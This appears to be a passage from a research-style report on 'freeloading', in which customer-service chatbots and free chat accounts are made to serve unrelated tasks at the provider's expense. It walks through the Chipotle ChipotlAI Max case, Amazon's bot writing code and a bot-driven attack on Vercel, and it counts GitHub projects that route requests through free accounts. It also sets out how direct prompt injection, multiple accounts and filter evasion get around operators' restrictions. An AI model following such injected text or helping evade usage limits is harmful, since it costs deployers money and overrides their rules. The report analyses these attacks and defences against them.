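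Such a detector cannot catch AReS, which sends each picture once and without a frame. A provider can limit what a user learns this way by returning less information. In Zhang and colleagues' satellite test with CLIP, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.1% when the service returned only its top label and that label's score. The local network had reached the same 80.1% without any service, so the queries did not improve accuracy. When the service returned only the top label, accuracy fell to 70.7%. Either restriction would also deny the full list of scores to honest customers who need it.

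## Customer-service chatbots and free accounts used as general model services

Tsai and colleagues paid for every query they sent to Clarifai and Microsoft, but visitors to a company's website can use its chatbot for free while the company pays for the computation. If the chatbot runs on a general language model, a visitor may be able to get it to write a program instead of answering a question about an order. Other people exploit the free accounts that AI companies offer by having their own software send requests through a web page or app built for human users.

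### Chipotle's chatbot and the coding tool

The US restaurant chain Chipotle launched its chatbot, Pepper, in 2020 to take orders. In March 2026 a post that appeared to show Pepper answering a programming question went viral. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) attributed the post to Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket, and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. The article lists Docket as a supplier of chatbot-testing tools, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject.

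Chipotle denied the story. Sally Evans, its external communications manager, called the post a Photoshop fake and wrote that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". Evans did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), the article in the trade publication CIO that published this reply, treats the Chipotle example as unconfirmed.

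After the post, two developers connected Pepper to OpenCode, a freely available coding tool, according to Wright (2026) in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper communicates with Chipotle's servers, and Rob Dezendorf made the connection. Dezendorf called the result ChipotlAI Max and presented it as a prank. Programmers could type requests into OpenCode and get answers at Chipotle's expense. The web-hosting company Vercel reports in *Protecting against token theft* that the project asked volunteers to do the same with the chatbots of Home Depot, Lowe's, Target and Starbucks.

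Wright reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to stop this, but quotes no statement from the company. Chipotle's denial concerned the March post and came before the reports about ChipotlAI Max. The denial is still hard to reconcile with those reports, because a coding tool would be useless if the chatbot behind it could not code. The published code and Chipotle's reported response suggest that the connection worked for a while, but neither Wright nor Vercel describes an independent test or says how many requests went through it.

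There is better evidence that people misused Amazon's customer-service chatbot. Visitors got it to write code and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO reproduced the misuse. A similar story about McDonald's was probably false. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a source familiar with the matter, who said an internal investigation had found no evidence for it.

The lawyers Wright consulted thought that using a free public chatbot in this way was highly unlikely to break the US law against computer hacking. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Chipotle's terms forbid altering its services beyond what their intended purpose requires, so the company might sue for breach of contract, though it would have trouble proving a significant loss. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, saw more risk in Dezendorf's step-by-step guide for copying the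 project, because the guide could help establish intent.

### What the owner pays

Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI estimates that an ordinary support question takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a simple programming task takes more than 2,000. If 5% of conversations each cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, they account for about a third of the bill. The 5% is hypothetical, and *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* gives no measured share for any company.

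The experts quoted there disagree about how much this matters. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people would bother, since they can use ChatGPT for free. Kale replies that free chatbots have usage limits, while many support chatbots have none and run on more capable models. Nader Henein of the research company Gartner points out that most large organizations pay a flat rate or run their own models, so a few extra requests would not cost them much.

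Vercel reports that an attack on its documentation chatbot on April 12, 2026, raised traffic to about ten times the normal level, with a peak of 1,300 requests a minute. Vercel calculates that this rate would have cost over $10,000 a day. That is about half a cent per request, far below the $2 that Vercel says one prompt to an agent running on a leading model could cost.

The peak did not last a day. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of automated requests over two days, and 500,000 requests would cost $2,500 at half a cent each. The company also blocked many of the requests before they reached the model, though it sells the defence it credits with stopping the attack. The attack was real but cost its victim fairly little. The operator of a chatbot with a more expensive model and no monitoring could lose much more.

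### Counting the projects

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, searched for such projects systematically in November 2026. They define freeloading as turning free access to a model, intended for users of a web page or app, into a separate interface for other programs, against the provider's conditions. A project had to meet three criteria:

- It gets free answers from a model service through that service's web page or app.
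- It offers other programs an interface of its own.
- It forwards their requests to the service and returns the answers.

The researchers first searched by hand and found 100 candidates, 76 of which met the criteria. Two researchers independently classified 70 of the candidates and agreed on nearly all of them. The team then used the 76 projects to work out what to look for in a larger search of GitHub, a site where developers share code.

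| Step in the larger search | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Search results, without duplicates | 5,181 |
| Lists of links and tutorials removed | 5,032 |
| Has an interface for other programs | 1,216 |
| Forwards requests and returns the answers | 767 |
| Uses free access, according to the provider's documents | 510 |
| Confirmed by hand | 507 |

In the fourth step, an AI model traced the requests through each project's code. The researchers also checked 100 rejected projects and found two that belonged in the study. If that rate held for all 4,522 rejected candidates, the search would have missed about 90 projects, though a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error. Corrections and the addition of the first set brought the total to 513.

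These projects contained 1,588 routes to 64 services, including Pepper. A route is a path through the code from an incoming request to a model and back. Grouping routes that differ only in details such as the format of the answer leaves 682. More than half of the projects used the web version of a general chatbot (DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT), so Pepper is not a typical target.

Of the 513 projects, 93% were created in 2026, which suggests rapid growth. But 283 contain code history older than the project itself, so many are partly copies of earlier work. The count misses projects deleted before the search, which may also make the growth look steeper than it was.

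The study cannot show how many requests these projects send or how much money providers lose, because it examined code and documents, not traffic. GitHub stars, which are similar to "likes", are also a poor measure of use. Half the projects had at most one star, while ten had 89% of all stars. The three most popular combine free access with other functions, so some people who starred them may never have used the free access. The search also covered only public code on GitHub, where criminal resellers have little reason to publish.

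Hou and colleagues found terms of use for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those expressly prohibited at least one of five practices. The table also includes services that restrict a practice only under certain conditions, such as when someone resells access for profit.

| Practice | Services that prohibit or restrict it (of 62) |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
| Passing the service on to others | 50 |
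| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly | 35 |

Some of the 513 projects may not break any rules. The definition excludes authorized use, but the three criteria are technical and do not cover whether a provider forbids what a project does. Both a student who connects one free account to a homemade program and someone who resells access from hundreds of accounts meet them.

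### Comparison with adversarial reprogramming

ChipotlAI Max had the aim that Elsayed and colleagues predicted in 2018, which was to get free computation for a task the model's owner never intended. It also fits their formula, h_g(f(h_f(x̃))) = g(x̃). The input x̃ is a programmer's request, and h_f rewrites it as a message to the chatbot f. The mapping h_g converts the reply into the format the coding tool expects, and the result should be close to g(x̃), the answer an ordinary coding model would give. But the formula describes almost any program that uses a chatbot, so fitting it is weak evidence that this is the attack they described.

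A better argument for calling this reprogramming is that the company deployed a system, made up of a model and the developer's instructions, to take customers' orders. Someone who gets that system to write code has changed its function through inputs alone, without altering the weights and at the owner's expense. Reprogramming also doesn't require a trained pattern, since Li and colleagues did it without one.

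The main argument against calling this adversarial reprogramming is that a general language model can already write code. If the owner deleted the chatbot's instructions, anyone could ask it for a program and get one. A photo classifier has no such instructions, and its answer to a picture of three squares is meaningless until the attacker has trained a frame to put around the picture and chosen which label stands for which count.

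| | Photo classifier that counts squares | Support chatbot that writes code | Free chat account connected to other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Labelling photographs | Helping customers | Answering a person's questions |
| Could the model already do the new task? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the attacker prepares | A trained frame and a label mapping | A suitable request and a conversion of formats | A conversion of formats, sometimes many accounts |
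| What stands in the way | The model's fixed labels | The developer's instructions | Terms of use and usage limits |

A frame trained on one network may fail on another, but a request for a sorting program works on almost any capable language model. Someone who loses access to one company's chatbot can therefore switch to another after adapting the connection, without training anything.

Freeloading is therefore better classified by the restriction it gets around. When a visitor's text overrides a support chatbot's instructions, the attack is direct prompt injection, the term that both CIO and Fast Company use. Someone using a free account for a general chatbot may have no instruction to override, because the chatbot is meant to write code, among other things. In that case, only the means of access, the number of accounts or the resale breaks the provider's rules. Both practices cause the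 harm foreseen in 2018, but a defence against trained patterns would not stop either of them.

### Limits on accounts and requests

A provider can limit how much each account or internet address may use, which works well against one person with one account. But attackers can spread requests over many accounts, and 304 of the 1,588 routes that Hou and colleagues traced could choose or switch between accounts. Hou and colleagues also cite an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

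Limits on requests per IP address had little effect on the attack against Vercel, because the requests came through large numbers of home internet connections. Vercel argues that providers should instead check every request for signs of automation. For example, an attacker might pay ten cents to get past each check and resell each stolen answer for one cent. With one check per 1,000-answer session, evasion costs a hundredth of a cent per answer, but with a check on every request, the attacker loses nine cents per answer.

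The calculation depends on evasion staying expensive, and Vercel says AI models can now easily solve traditional image CAPTCHAs. Vercel gives no false-positive rate for its product, so a buyer can't tell how many real visitors it would block. A check for automation also doesn't stop a person from typing a programming question into the chat window by hand, though one person typing can't use much computation.

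Companies can also cap the length of each answer, but a freeloader can get around the cap by splitting a task into parts, and a customer with a complicated problem may receive an incomplete reply. Kale recommends tracking the total tokens used per session and looking for conversations that do not resemble support requests.

### Rejecting off-topic questions

Many companies rely on instructions to keep a chatbot on topic. Kale calls these "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism", because the model may follow a visitor's text instead. Ian Jacobs of Opus Research, quoted by CX Foundation, recommends building the restriction into the product, so that it refuses or redirects anything outside subjects such as orders, shops and loyalty points. For example, a second model can review each question. This adds cost and may delay the answer, although the two models can run at the same time.

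Off-topic requests can be hard to identify, because a shopper who asks for a spaghetti recipe may be about to buy the ingredients, and one who asks about a chemical may have an allergy. Fast Company reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but, in the same case, listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Reddit users said that Amazon was using a simple keyword filter and that they had found ways around it.

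A filter that blocks off-topic use of a chatbot can lose more in sales than it saves. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 5,000 are off topic. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 2% of real customers stops 4,500 off-topic conversations and turns away 1,900 customers. If one in a hundred of those customers abandons a $10 order, the company loses $190 in sales. At half a cent per conversation, about what each request cost Vercel, the filter saves $22.50. It breaks even when an off-topic conversation costs about four cents, and at $2 it would save $9,000.

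Missing a malicious file usually does far more harm than a false alarm, but for a support chatbot that is cheap to run, rejecting a real customer's question may do more harm than answering an off-topic one. The operator should then set the threshold high enough to reject only questions that are almost certainly off topic. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers well. This is reasonable while the bill is small, but a project like ChipotlAI Max can connect many outside users to the same chatbot at once.

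A company can use a model with few abilities beyond customer service instead of filtering the questions. Kate Leggett of the research company Forrester advises replacing general language models with small ones trained for a particular subject and run on the company's own systems, though she considers this the most expensive option. A chatbot that only selects from a fixed set of written answers would be even more restricted. A freeloader could no longer ask it to write code, and would have to use adversarial reprogramming in the original sense, by finding inputs that make its choice of answer carry information about another task. Customers with unusual questions would also get less help, because the chatbot would lack the flexibility that makes a general model attractive.
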